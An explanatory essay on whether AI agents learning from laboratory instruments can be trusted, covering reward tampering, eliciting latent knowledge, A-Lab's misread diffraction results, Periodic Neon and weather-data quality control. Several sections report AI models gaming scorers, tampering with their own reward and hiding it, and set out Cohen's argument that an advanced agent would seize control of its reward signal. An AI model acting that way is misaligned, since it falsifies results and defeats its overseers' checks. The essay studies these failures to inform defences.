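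Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, gave a talk in December 2025 on how human-like an AI's motives need to be for it to be safe. He thinks those motives could well turn out to be strange, but he doesn't think disaster automatically follows. The argument for disaster, as he describes it, assumes an AI that takes over the world and pursues its values to the extreme, so that even a small error in those values is fatal. Carlsmith wouldn't trust a human with that much power either. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions in safe ways and let people correct them or shut them down. Such a system might refuse an abhorrent order, but it wouldn't resist retraining. He thinks nobody has shown that a slightly imperfect version of such a system would be catastrophic.

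He compares such a system to an image classifier. The classifier can mislabel a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus, which no person would do, but it still classifies most new photographs reasonably well. Similarly, an AI could be strange in many situations and still be safe in those where failure would be catastrophic.

Carlsmith also gives text a larger role than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Natural selection favoured animals that passed on their genes, but the animals had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't adopt it as a goal. A text-trained model does have concepts such as goodness and honesty, which training could turn into motives. But he doesn't assume human-like motives would be safe, because an AI is in a very strange position for a human-like mind, and many of the controls people want to place on AI would be unethical if applied to a person.

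Carlsmith's argument depends on several conditions. Developers must prevent scheming by some means other than tests, which a scheming system would pass, and the system must behave safely the first time it has a real chance to take over. He therefore recommends testing a system thoroughly at a fixed level of ability, then giving it more freedom without also making it more capable.

That advice is hard to follow with the agents Silver and Sutton propose, which never stop learning. An agent that passed its tests in March could have learned from thousands of experiments by June, so the results would apply to an earlier version of it. A laboratory could freeze the agent's weights while it works and repeat the tests after each round of training, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

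Carlsmith hopes to keep such systems safe by having them reject certain actions outright, as an honest person refuses to lie even when a lie would be useful. People with slightly different ideas of honesty can still live together, so the system's idea of honesty might not have to match people's exactly. But the system needs some idea of what a lie is. A language model that later trains on laboratory results starts with one, although the training might weaken it. A model trained only on instrument readings might learn that some reports are followed by a lower reward without learning that those reports were lies.

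## Whether a reward read from a sensor can be trusted

The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton favour reach the training program as sensor readings, but people care about the state of the world that those readings are meant to measure. A reading can misrepresent that state by accident, as when a thermometer drifts, or because the system that earns the reward has changed the reading.

### Changing the reading instead of the world

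Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two with notation that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

O = O(S; Θ_O)

R = R(O; Θ_R)

S is the state of the world and O is the reading. Θ_O describes how the sensor turns the state into a reading, and Θ_R describes the rule that turns the reading into a reward. An agent can earn more by improving S, as people intend. It can also alter Θ_R, such as by editing the scoring program, or alter Θ_O so that the same state gives a better reading. Altering Θ_O is called input tampering. Byrnes's fitness assistant does this by attaching a step counter to a paint shaker. The term covers only changes outside the range that the designers intended, because a robot also changes what its camera records when it turns its head.

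Suppose an agent in the powder laboratory has a recipe that converts 60% of the powder, and its reward is the conversion that the diffractometer reports. If it spends its one week working on the recipe, it has a 50% chance of raising conversion to 80%. If it spends the week interfering with the measurement, it has a 60% chance of adding 30 percentage points to the reading.

| Plan | Expected reading | Expected conversion |
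|---|---|---|
| Work on the recipe | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 | 70 |
| Interfere with the measurement | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 | 60 |

An agent that maximizes the expected reading will interfere. If its chance of succeeding were q instead of 60%, interfering would give an expected reading of 60 + 30q, which is more than 70 only when q is above one third. An unskilled agent would therefore work honestly on the recipe, but would switch to interfering once it became skilled enough, with no change in its reward or goal.

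Everitt and colleagues use a grid game in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. Certain squares add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. From this they conclude only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper. They trace the causal routes from an action to a reward, a method that can rule out such a reason but can't prove that an agent has one.

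If an agent plans its next recipe from the same sensor readings that set its reward, it has some reason not to tamper with them, because corrupting them would also deprive it of the information it needs to plan. That reason disappears if the agent has another source of that information. A laboratory that gives its agent extra cameras, but still computes the reward from the diffractometer alone, therefore gives the agent less reason to leave the diffractometer's readings intact.

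Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies. One is to base the reward on everything the agent has done and observed, and to give it only for a sequence of actions known to complete the task. This works in principle, but anyone who knew the right sequence could simply program it. The other is to compute the reward from the agent's own estimate of the world. An agent that has caused the diffractometer to give a false reading still estimates that 60% of the powder has converted, so it gains nothing. But the reward program has to be written for the way the agent stores its estimate, and further training can change that. A stored pair of numbers such as (0.9, 0.1) might mean "probably converted" before retraining and "probably not" afterwards.

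### Why an advanced agent might do it

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward signal. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward follows the number on the box and the hypothesis that it follows the number the camera records. To find out which is right, the agent could put paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the number on the paper, and from then on it would concentrate on what the camera records. More energy would always help it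 protect the camera, and people need that energy too.

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* covers them and the ways they might fail.

| Assumption | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does | It isn't trying to work out where reward comes from |
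| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | Its designers made it pessimistic, or tied it closely to human behaviour |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the idea that its goal is the physical signal | It has only ever dealt with a small closed world, such as a chessboard |
| 4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and cheap whichever is true | It plans only a short way ahead, or has stopped learning |
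| 5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | People have sealed it in so well that such an argument exists |
| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win | Nobody ever builds an agent that advanced |

The first four assumptions concern whether an agent would try to control its reward, and the last two concern whether it could succeed. Cohen estimates a 10% chance that every dangerous agent careless developers build would happen to break at least one assumption, and calls that estimate optimistic.

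The small statistical model in most self-driving laboratories violates several of these assumptions because it deals only with furnace settings and yields. A language model trained on laboratory results is a harder case for the third assumption, because its training text also covered diffractometers and it can represent the possibility that a reading is wrong.

A laboratory may also satisfy the fourth assumption without a deliberate experiment. If the diffractometer reads five points high for a week before anyone calibrates it, that week's rewards depend on the faulty reading rather than on the powder itself, and an agent with good records could notice this. If staff recomputed old rewards after each calibration, the rewards would depend on the corrected record, which is closer to what people want but which an agent might still influence.

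### Turner's objection

Alex Turner thinks this reasoning misunderstands reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it and doesn't automatically become something the agent wants. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of recognizing, grasping and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious motive to press it, since doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

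Selecting agents for high reward also doesn't show that they will pursue reward itself, because that selection favours agents that pursue anything that went along with reward in training, including a clean floor. Turner, like Carlsmith, points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce animals that pursue it.

Cohen treats Turner's objection as a denial of the first assumption, since an agent that doesn't pursue reward doesn't need theories about where reward comes from. But the objection is more fundamental, because Cohen, Hutter and Osborne start from an idealized agent that plans towards a goal it learns about from signals such as reward, and Turner denies that training produces an agent whose goal is reward. Turner also rejects the experiment in the fourth assumption, arguing that a sensible agent won't try everything once.

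Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can do well only by finding out what produces the score and then pursuing that, and Cohen expects it to use the same strategy in other settings. The example does show that a versatile agent must be able to treat a score as evidence about what to do. The argument that the agent would use the strategy elsewhere is weaker. The strategy would prove "effective" there only to an agent that already judged its success by reward, and whether the agent does so is the point in dispute.

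How much Turner's objection should reassure a laboratory depends on how its agent works. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly rather than having it plan with a model of the world. Developers commonly train language models this way. An agent that instead predicts future readings and searches for the plan with the highest one is pursuing the reading by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that Gwern Branwen thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also conceded in 2022 that starting from a pretrained language model changes the analysis, because such a model already has the concept of reward and training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

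A more practical limit is that an agent can tamper with a measurement without wanting reward. The alloy agent could start milling thicker samples by trial and error alone, and training would strengthen that habit just as it strengthens putting rubbish in the bin. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands what pressing it would do. But nobody can keep a laboratory agent away from everything that affects a measurement, because its job is to prepare the samples.

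The experimental evidence so far mostly fits Turner's view. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials designed to tempt them, and tried to hide it in seven of those. It also cites a study that found no sign of models seeking reward beyond the task they were given. Still, a rate of about one in 730 trials is high enough to matter in a training run with millions of attempts, because each success makes the next more likely.

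### Asking a system what it knows

The system that produced a sensor reading may have the best information about whether the reading is false. Rewarding an agent according to its own estimate of the world would use that information, but Cohen objects that this requires people to write a perfect model of the world by hand. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for a way to extract the information from a model that has learned it.

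*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake. But a model that correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after such a plan must somehow have represented the swap. People could avoid the plan if the model would answer "Is the diamond still there?"

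The obvious method is to train a second part of the model, the reporter, on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would do equally well on these cases. A direct translator puts what the model represents into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. In the powder laboratory, if the model represents the conversion as 60% and the diffractometer's reading as a mistaken 90%, the translator answers 60% and the simulator answers 90%. They agree whenever the instrument is right, so training on those cases can't distinguish them.

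Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out the simulator with better training data. Someone who secretly planned a deception could label it correctly, and AI assistants could help people understand more complicated plans. For each method, they found a possible world in which training could still produce the simulator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so a counterexample doesn't show that a method would usually fail.

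Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator that scores the answers makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training method that doesn't favor any of the equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system will simulate it, because copying the mistakes scores better than answering honestly.

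One example is a weather station whose wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. If a second station checks the answers, a capable system has a reason to estimate the real wind from the first station's other readings. If the jammed gauge were the only check, the system would keep getting full reward for answering "no wind". Laboratories have many faults of this type, since a miscalibrated instrument produces the same error every day.

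The theorem covers only training that judges a system by its behaviour, so it wouldn't apply to a method that also examined a model's internal activity or that made honest reporters easier to learn. Friedl and colleagues point out that the theorem does apply to systems that aren't agents, including Bengio's Scientist AI. LawZero's rule against learning from the effects of answers removes a motive to steer events, but it doesn't make training favour the translator, so LawZero would have to rely on its separate claim that dangerous predictors are rare.

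### Experiments on false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from Redwood Research, reported the first experiments to test this kind of detection. They used four new text datasets, in which each example has several measurements of one fact. In the simplest, short programs may or may not remove a diamond from a vault, and three checks test whether it is still there. In another, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system with a profit target and predicted what an auditor would find. The detectors could learn from a trusted set, where every measurement was right, and from a larger untrusted set, where all the measurements sometimes agreed on something false.

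The most successful idea was to learn from failed tampering. When someone tries to falsify three measurements and manages only two, the readings disagree, and a detector can learn what such cases look like inside the model. This worked better than simple methods on the vault programs, the stories and a third set about altered text. On the fourth set, which was about whether a computer program was correct, no new method beat the simple ones. Neither that set nor the altered texts contained strong traces of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the falsifications themselves, so no system in the study was learning to avoid the detectors.

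ARC had proposed a related approach the year before in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The approach looks for differences in how a prediction arises, to distinguish "the camera will show a diamond because one is there" from the same prediction with another cause.

Later work has used more capable models. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Auditors then tried to discover the fact, and did best by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew there was a secret because they had planted it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good its supervision is, then asking it, once deployed, to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator.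 The method depends on the model generalizing to an evaluator it did not encounter in training, so ARC's question about what a reporter learns from easy cases applies here too.

Models have gamed scores in automated research. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes training a model to propose scientific ideas, with a second language model as judge. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds through the data, then rose sharply and was close to the maximum of 1 by the eleventh, even though the ideas had not improved. The model was submitting answers with no content, and the judge, which had been given the correct idea, was filling in what was missing. The researchers discovered this by reading answers that had received full marks, and then changed the judge.

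*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash, when asked to invent a scheduling algorithm for cloud computing, sometimes looked for a way to exploit the scoring program instead. Legitimate solutions scored up to about 0.01 and exploits usually scored above 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. That was reasonable for their purpose, but in a real search for discoveries, the same rule would discard a legitimate breakthrough that scored above the cutoff and keep an exploit that scored below it.

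*CheatBench* (2026) finds that current agents often cheat across ten categories of task, although the measured rate depends on how testers word the task and what tools they allow. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) finds that when agents modify their own software, corrupted measurements can persist into later versions and accumulate. A closed loop in a laboratory has a similar weakness, because the system also uses each false reading to choose the next experiment.

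None of these cases involved a physical instrument, perhaps partly because few models have trained on physical results. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) found only one large agent trained on such results, Periodic Neon, which used its developer's own laboratory data and was tested only on analysing X-ray diffraction. Physical instruments are harder to interfere with than scoring programs, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases like these, advises developers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

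### What the usual checks assume

Extra sensors help if no single action can distort all their readings. In the powder example, suppose the reward is the lowest of several readings, and the agent has to falsify each one separately, with a 60% chance of success each time. With two instruments, interfering is worth 60 + 30 × 0.36, or 70.8, which is slightly better than honest work at 70. With three, it is worth 66.5, so the agent does better by improving the recipe. But if one property of the sample can distort all three readings at once, interfering is worth 78 again, however many such instruments the laboratory adds. Instruments that work on different physical principles are therefore more useful than copies of the same one.

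Comparing a device with another of the same type can reveal a change to one of them. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) describes such a check for equipment used in nuclear inspections. Measurements from one detector at many random settings serve as a signature for testing another detector of the same type. Manufacturing differences and wear also change the output, so inspectors have to know how much untampered detectors differ.

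Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might find a plan that defeats them all, and they think it unwise to run a system if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. This concern justifies caution about very advanced systems, but it is a poor reason for a laboratory in 2026 to do without a second instrument.

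Hidden repeat tests are cheaper than they sound. Suppose an outside laboratory repeats a random share f of the runs, and a run earns nothing if the two results disagree. Interfering is then worth

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 90 × (1 − f) = 78 − 54f

which falls below 70 once f is above 15%. Even if the agent's interference always worked, repeating 23% of runs would be enough. This assumes that the agent can't predict which runs will be repeated, and that whatever misled the first instrument doesn't mislead the second. If the same fault fooled both laboratories half the time, they would have to repeat twice as many runs. A signed log of the readings wouldn't help with this, since it shows only that nobody changed a number after the instrument produced it.

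Human spot checks have the best record so far, since people found the empty scientific ideas and the scheduling shortcut by reading the output. They work when the checker can recognize what is wrong. Cohen doubts that they would stop a very advanced agent, because any plan to take control would already have to look innocent. If the checkers' mistakes follow a pattern, rewarding what passes their checks trains a system to reproduce those mistakes.

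A laboratory has an advantage over the vault because it can keep the powder. Somebody can dissolve a stored sample next month and measure it by a slower, more reliable method that the agent had no chance to affect. For the later measurement to correct the training as well as the record, the laboratory has to hold back the reward until the result arrives, or be willing to retrain the agent from an earlier version.

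## Whether more measurement corrects mistakes

A system can reach false conclusions even when nobody has tampered with its instruments. Silver and Sutton expect further experience to correct such conclusions, and it often does. But some errors stay the same size however many readings the system takes, and one common kind grows as the system searches more widely.

### A constant offset and a lucky reading

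Suppose a sample's true value is 10, and an instrument adds a constant offset b of 0.5 and random noise with a standard deviation σ of 1. The average of n readings is then

average = 10 + b + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √n

Averaging 10,000 readings reduces the typical noise from about 1 to about 0.01, but the offset is still 0.5. The typical overall error is √(b² + σ²/n), where b is the offset, σ is the typical noise in one reading and n is the number of readings. It falls from 1.12 for one reading to 0.51 for a hundred, and more readings barely reduce it further.

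Meanwhile the system becomes more certain. After 10,000 readings it would report 10.5, give or take 0.02, a range that excludes the true value of 10. If a program used Bayes' rule to choose between 10 and 10.5 without allowing for an offset, it would typically favour 10.5 by about 270,000 to 1 after only 100 readings.

No number of further readings would reveal the offset, because they depend only on the sum of the true value and the offset. A true value of 10 with an offset of 0.5 fits the readings exactly as well as a true value of 9 with an offset of 1.5. The system can find the offset by measuring an independent standard. If a reference sample with a certified value of 20 reads 20.5, the offset is 0.5 and the system can subtract it, assuming the certificate is right and the offset is the same at 10 as at 20.

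Averaging readings from several instruments can also reduce error. If 25 instruments have unrelated offsets with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average will typically be wrong by about 0.1. But if the manufacturer adjusted all 25 against the same faulty reference, they share an offset, and averaging does not remove it.

When a system keeps the sample with the highest reading, that reading is probably too high because of luck, and the error grows with the number of samples measured. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 identical samples, each with a true value of 10, and measures each one once with no offset and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest reading will average about 12.5, so the system would record a large improvement where none exists. With 10,000 samples, the highest reading would average about 13.9.

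Repeating the measurement does correct the mistake in this case, provided that the laboratory uses only the second reading of the winning sample, which will average 10. Averaging it with the first would give 11.25, because the sample was selected for a first reading that was high by chance.

Real samples usually differ, so the one with the highest reading is often better than average, but by less than it seems. If the true values average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and measurement error also has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 readings averages about 13.5. That sample's true value averages about 11.8, so about half of the apparent gain is luck.

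If a learning system gets a lucky result and keeps repeating the recipe, it will get ordinary results and lower its estimate. But a model trained on a file of record-breaking results, each measured once, will learn the effects of chance along with the chemistry.

Published research has a similar fault. In an interview reported in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Liam Fedus of Periodic Labs calls the experiments described online a heavily biased sample, because nearly all of them worked. Fedus adds that papers omit important details and that two groups running the same experiment can reach different conclusions. Instrument data has a clear advantage over text here, because a laboratory that keeps all 100 readings can see that they scatter around 10.

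Repeating a test leaves less money for testing other candidates. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each biomedical test as slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that can afford 100 tests can try 100 candidates once or 50 candidates twice, and a program that only looks for the highest reading will try 100 candidates once.

The cheapest compromise is to repeat only the tests that gave positive results. Claude's scorpion-toxin project tested 211 proteins, and 17 met the criteria for binding. If the test wrongly passed 1% of proteins that don't bind, about two of those 17 would be false positives. Retesting all 17 would cost about $12,000, at about $700 a protein, and would catch most false positives that occurred by chance. It wouldn't catch a protein that doesn't bind but consistently passes the test for some other reason.

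### What A-Lab's software misread

A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, became the best-known case of such a repeatable mistake. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Calculations had predicted the targets would be stable. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then passed each product to an X-ray diffractometer.

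Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. For X-rays of wavelength λ and layers a distance d apart, a peak appears at the angle θ where

λ = 2d sin θ

Each crystal therefore produces its own pattern of peaks, and a mixture produces several patterns on top of each other. A-Lab's software read them in two steps. A neural network first proposed which crystals were present. Nobody had measured patterns for the targets, so the team simulated them from the predicted structures and adjusted them for known errors in the calculations. A second program then carried out Rietveld refinement, a standard method that calculates the pattern a proposed mixture would produce and adjusts the mixture to minimize

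Σ wᵢ ( observedᵢ − calculatedᵢ )²

where i runs over the measured angles and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. The result includes an estimate of how much of each crystal the product contains. A-Lab treated the target's share as the yield, and used it to decide whether to try another recipe.

Refinement can show that a proposed structure fits badly, but it can't propose one that is missing from the list, and someone has to set the standard for a good enough fit. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all the reported successes and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some fits were too poor to mean anything. In other cases the software had fitted a different structure from the one the A-Lab paper named, or had correctly identified a compound that was already known.

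The most common problem was disorder. A predicted crystal might contain two metals that alternate in a regular order, while a known material has the same metals scattered at random over the same positions. Both produce strong peaks at nearly the same angles. The ordered version also produces some weak extra peaks, because its pattern of atoms takes longer to repeat. If those weak peaks are missing, there is no evidence for the ordered version, but software given only that version can still match the strong peaks and report a success. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

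Repeating these experiments would have produced the same powder, peaks and wrong answer, even with a diffractometer in perfect condition, because the systematic error was in the list of structures that the software considered. The evidence against the claims was already in A-Lab's diffraction patterns, and the critics found it by reading them again.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied publicly that a person could fit the patterns better than the software had, and that the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robots, since making a known disordered material is still a successful synthesis and the critics didn't show that the machines had failed to make anything. It is a weaker defence of a paper with "novel materials" in its title. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) report in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance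 of human oversight* that Nature eventually published a formal correction in which the researchers revised the paper's status and acknowledged its limitations.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* calls the general mistake claim drift, in which a claim that the evidence supports turns into a stronger one that it doesn't. A run in a self-driving laboratory can support the claim that the system made a target according to stated criteria, but it doesn't automatically show that the target is new. No X-ray measurement can reveal whether somebody reported a compound 30 years ago, so establishing novelty also requires a proper search of the published literature, even if the X-ray patterns are read perfectly.

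Misreading is more serious when real discoveries are rare. Suppose software recognizes 90% of true successes but also passes 20% of failures. If a laboratory makes 40 of its 58 targets, the software will report about 40 successes, of which 9% are false. If the laboratory makes only five, the software will report about 15 successes, of which 70% are false. Laboratories that search for new materials are usually closer to the second situation.

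A closed-loop system can also choose later experiments based on a misread result. A-Lab kept a list of the reactions it had observed between pairs of ingredients, and used it to skip recipes whose outcomes it could infer. This saved time when the list was right, but a wrong entry could cause A-Lab to skip the experiment that would have revealed the error.

### What checks Periodic Neon

Periodic Labs chose this same step, reading diffraction patterns, for its first model. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-founded the company, also co-wrote the A-Lab paper. DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026) describes the model, Periodic Neon, which the company announced in September 2026. Periodic started with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model with about a trillion parameters. It trained the model further on scientific papers, code and results from its own laboratory, then used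 reinforcement learning on its experimental data.

Fedus says that once even a small laboratory was running, the staff could no longer make sense of all the data it produced. A complicated sample can take an expert several hours to analyse. Neon now analyses diffraction patterns at Periodic's laboratory in Menlo Park, California, which runs day and night.

The company tested Neon on FrontierXRD, a set of 134 real samples that are hard even for experts. Neon succeeded on 55.3% of them, compared with 2.7% for Kimi K2.6 before the extra training. 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on about 40% with the same tools. GPT-6 Astra also scored below Neon and cost over $7 a sample, compared with about $4 for Neon.

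Much of the performance comes from the tools, which give the model the details of the experiment, databases of materials and software for analysing patterns. NetEase reports that, at a similar cost per sample, Periodic's tools produced 3.8 times the success rate of a system built on Claude Code with standard diffraction software. Neon's lead over Kimi comes from training on a mix of papers, code and laboratory results, so the scores don't show how much the laboratory results contributed.

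A 55.3% success rate on these samples is better than it sounds. DeepTech深科技 reports that, among the complex samples with an accepted answer, a pattern contained about five different crystals on average. If a system identified each of five crystals correctly 89% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole mixture right only about 55% of the time. Periodic also tested the models on 198 tasks from families of compounds that it had kept out of Neon's training. Neon again beat the other leading models, although the company acknowledges that these tasks were easier. This is good evidence that Neon learned a skill and didn't merely memorize compounds.

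But the tests measure agreement with accepted answers, which may be wrong. If experts reached those answers by studying the same diffraction patterns, a mistake they usually make would count as correct when Neon made it too. For example, a model trained to label disordered crystals as ordered would score well on a test with the same mislabelling. Keeping whole families of compounds out of training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it could appear in every family.

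A list of each sample's ingredients lets a system that interprets the patterns rule out crystals containing other elements. But telling the system what the laboratory was trying to make might lead it to identify that target too readily, and A-Lab's simulated patterns show how easily an expected answer can fit. One inexpensive test would be to give Neon the same pattern twice, with a different target each time, and see whether its answer changes.

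A stronger test would use samples whose composition is known without X-rays. A technician could grind together 60 grams of one pure crystal and 40 grams of another, then check whether Neon's results are 60% and 40%. Such mixtures are probably easier to analyse than real products, which contain strained and half-formed crystals, so the laboratory would also need to send some real samples for another kind of measurement, such as neutron diffraction. Neutrons can distinguish some metals that are next to each other in the periodic table and almost indistinguishable with X-rays.

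Fedus accepts the need for outside checks. 机器之心 reports that the company won't compromise on calibrating a laboratory's results and then comparing them with simulations and published work. These comparisons would catch many errors, but they are less independent than they look. Neon learned from published work, which has the bias towards success that Fedus describes. And if the idea of an ordered crystal came from a simulation, the same simulation may well support the mistaken reading too.

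The checks will matter more as Periodic extends Neon to planning experiments, designing recipes and deciding what to try next. The training data also doubles every month. If Neon's own readings were used as correct answers to train the next version, a consistent mistake would look more and more like established knowledge.

### How weather services catch bad readings

Weather services have dealt with unreliable instruments for much longer than self-driving laboratories have. They receive huge numbers of readings every day from satellites, aircraft, balloons, ships and ground stations, far too many for people to inspect. Software first removes impossible values, such as a ship whose reported position is on land. It then compares each remaining reading y with f, the value that the latest short forecast predicts for that place and time. A simple rule rejects the reading if

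|y − f| > k × √(σ_y² + σ_f²)

where σ_y is the instrument's typical error, σ_f the forecast's, and k a limit that the service chooses. Suppose the forecast is 12 °C with a typical error of 1.2 degrees, the thermometer's is 0.9, and k is 4. The limit is then 6 degrees, so the system accepts a reading of 15 °C and rejects one of 19 °C. Comparisons with neighbouring stations provide another check.

This rule can discard correct readings when the forecast is wrong. In a violent storm, a discarded pressure reading may be the most valuable measurement available. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore adopted a gentler method, which Tavolato and Isaksen (2015) describe in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control in the ECMWF 4D-Var*. Beyond a certain distance from the forecast, a reading's pull on the estimate stops growing. If that distance is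 two standard deviations, a reading four away pulls no harder than a reading two away. A true extreme can still change the estimate, especially if several stations report it, but a single broken barometer has limited effect.

Neither rule catches a small constant offset, because each reading is close enough to the forecast to pass. To find one, weather services average the difference between readings and forecasts over many readings. If a satellite sensor reads half a degree warmer than the forecast for weeks, the system estimates a correction, which can depend on conditions such as the sensor's viewing angle. ECMWF updates these corrections in the same calculation that estimates the weather.

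An average difference of half a degree between the satellite and the forecast may come from an error in the forecast. Suppose the true temperature is 10 °C, the satellite measures it accurately, and the forecast model runs 1 degree too cold. If the forecast is the only standard, the system concludes that the satellite reads 1 degree too warm and corrects the reading to 9 °C. Thousands of corrected readings will then agree with the forecast, which will look like evidence that the correction was right.

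ECMWF avoids this by anchoring the system to instruments that it leaves uncorrected, or corrects by other means. Good weather balloons are one kind of anchor. Another measures how the atmosphere bends and delays radio signals from navigation satellites. That method relies on atomic clocks, so its errors have little in common with those of a heat sensor. A balloon reading of 10 °C would show that the forecast was too cold. There are many fewer anchors than satellite readings, but they help show whether an error lies in the forecast or in the satellite readings, which the satellite readings alone can't show.

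### Forecasts learned directly from observations

Most AI weather models rely on this work because they learn from a reanalysis such as ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining checked and corrected observations with a physical model. Newer systems try to use observations more directly, and two of the best known do so in different ways.

*End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025) describes Aardvark Weather, a system that takes observations as its input. Its global forecasts outperformed the main American forecasting system on many variables and time ranges, with only about a tenth of the usual input data. Its forecasts for individual stations were useful up to ten days ahead. Aardvark makes forecasts without a physical model, but it learned what the state of the atmosphere should look like from ERA5, a dataset that was produced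 with a physical model and includes corrections made by people.

*GraphDOP: Towards skilful data-driven medium-range weather forecasts* (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECMWF model trained without any reanalysis. The model receives recent readings and learns to predict later ones, including those from satellites and ground stations. It produced skilful forecasts of several weather variables up to five days ahead. GraphDOP is one of the closest existing systems to a model that learns only from instruments.

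The result supports Silver and Sutton's view. A model can learn a lot about how the atmosphere behaves from measurements alone, without physicists' equations, and can avoid the mistakes in those equations. In the example of the cold forecast model, training a system directly on readings would not teach it to lower the satellite's correct temperature by a degree.

A constant offset in some instruments may not matter. Suppose a satellite always reads 2 degrees too warm and the ground thermometers are accurate. A model that learns to predict the thermometer readings from the satellite data will in effect subtract 2 degrees, even if nobody knows about the offset. But if the satellite's sensor drifts to 2.5 degrees too warm after training ends, the predictions will be half a degree too warm until somebody adjusts or retrains the model. Comparing the predictions with the thermometer readings will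 reveal the change.

An offset in the thermometers is harder to find. If they all read half a degree too high, the model gets the best possible score by predicting temperatures that are half a degree too high, and testing it against the same thermometers doesn't reveal the error. This hardly matters to someone deciding whether to carry a coat, but it matters a great deal to a climate scientist looking for a change of half a degree over several decades, because new and old instruments may have different offsets.

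### What happened to the ozone readings

The discovery of the ozone hole is often told as a warning about automatic checks. British Antarctic Survey scientists found the hole first, using an old instrument on the ground. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) announced the loss in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. At Halley Bay, the October average had fallen from roughly 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to roughly 200 by 1984. In the popular version, NASA's satellite had already recorded the hole for years, but its software supposedly threw the low readings away as errors.

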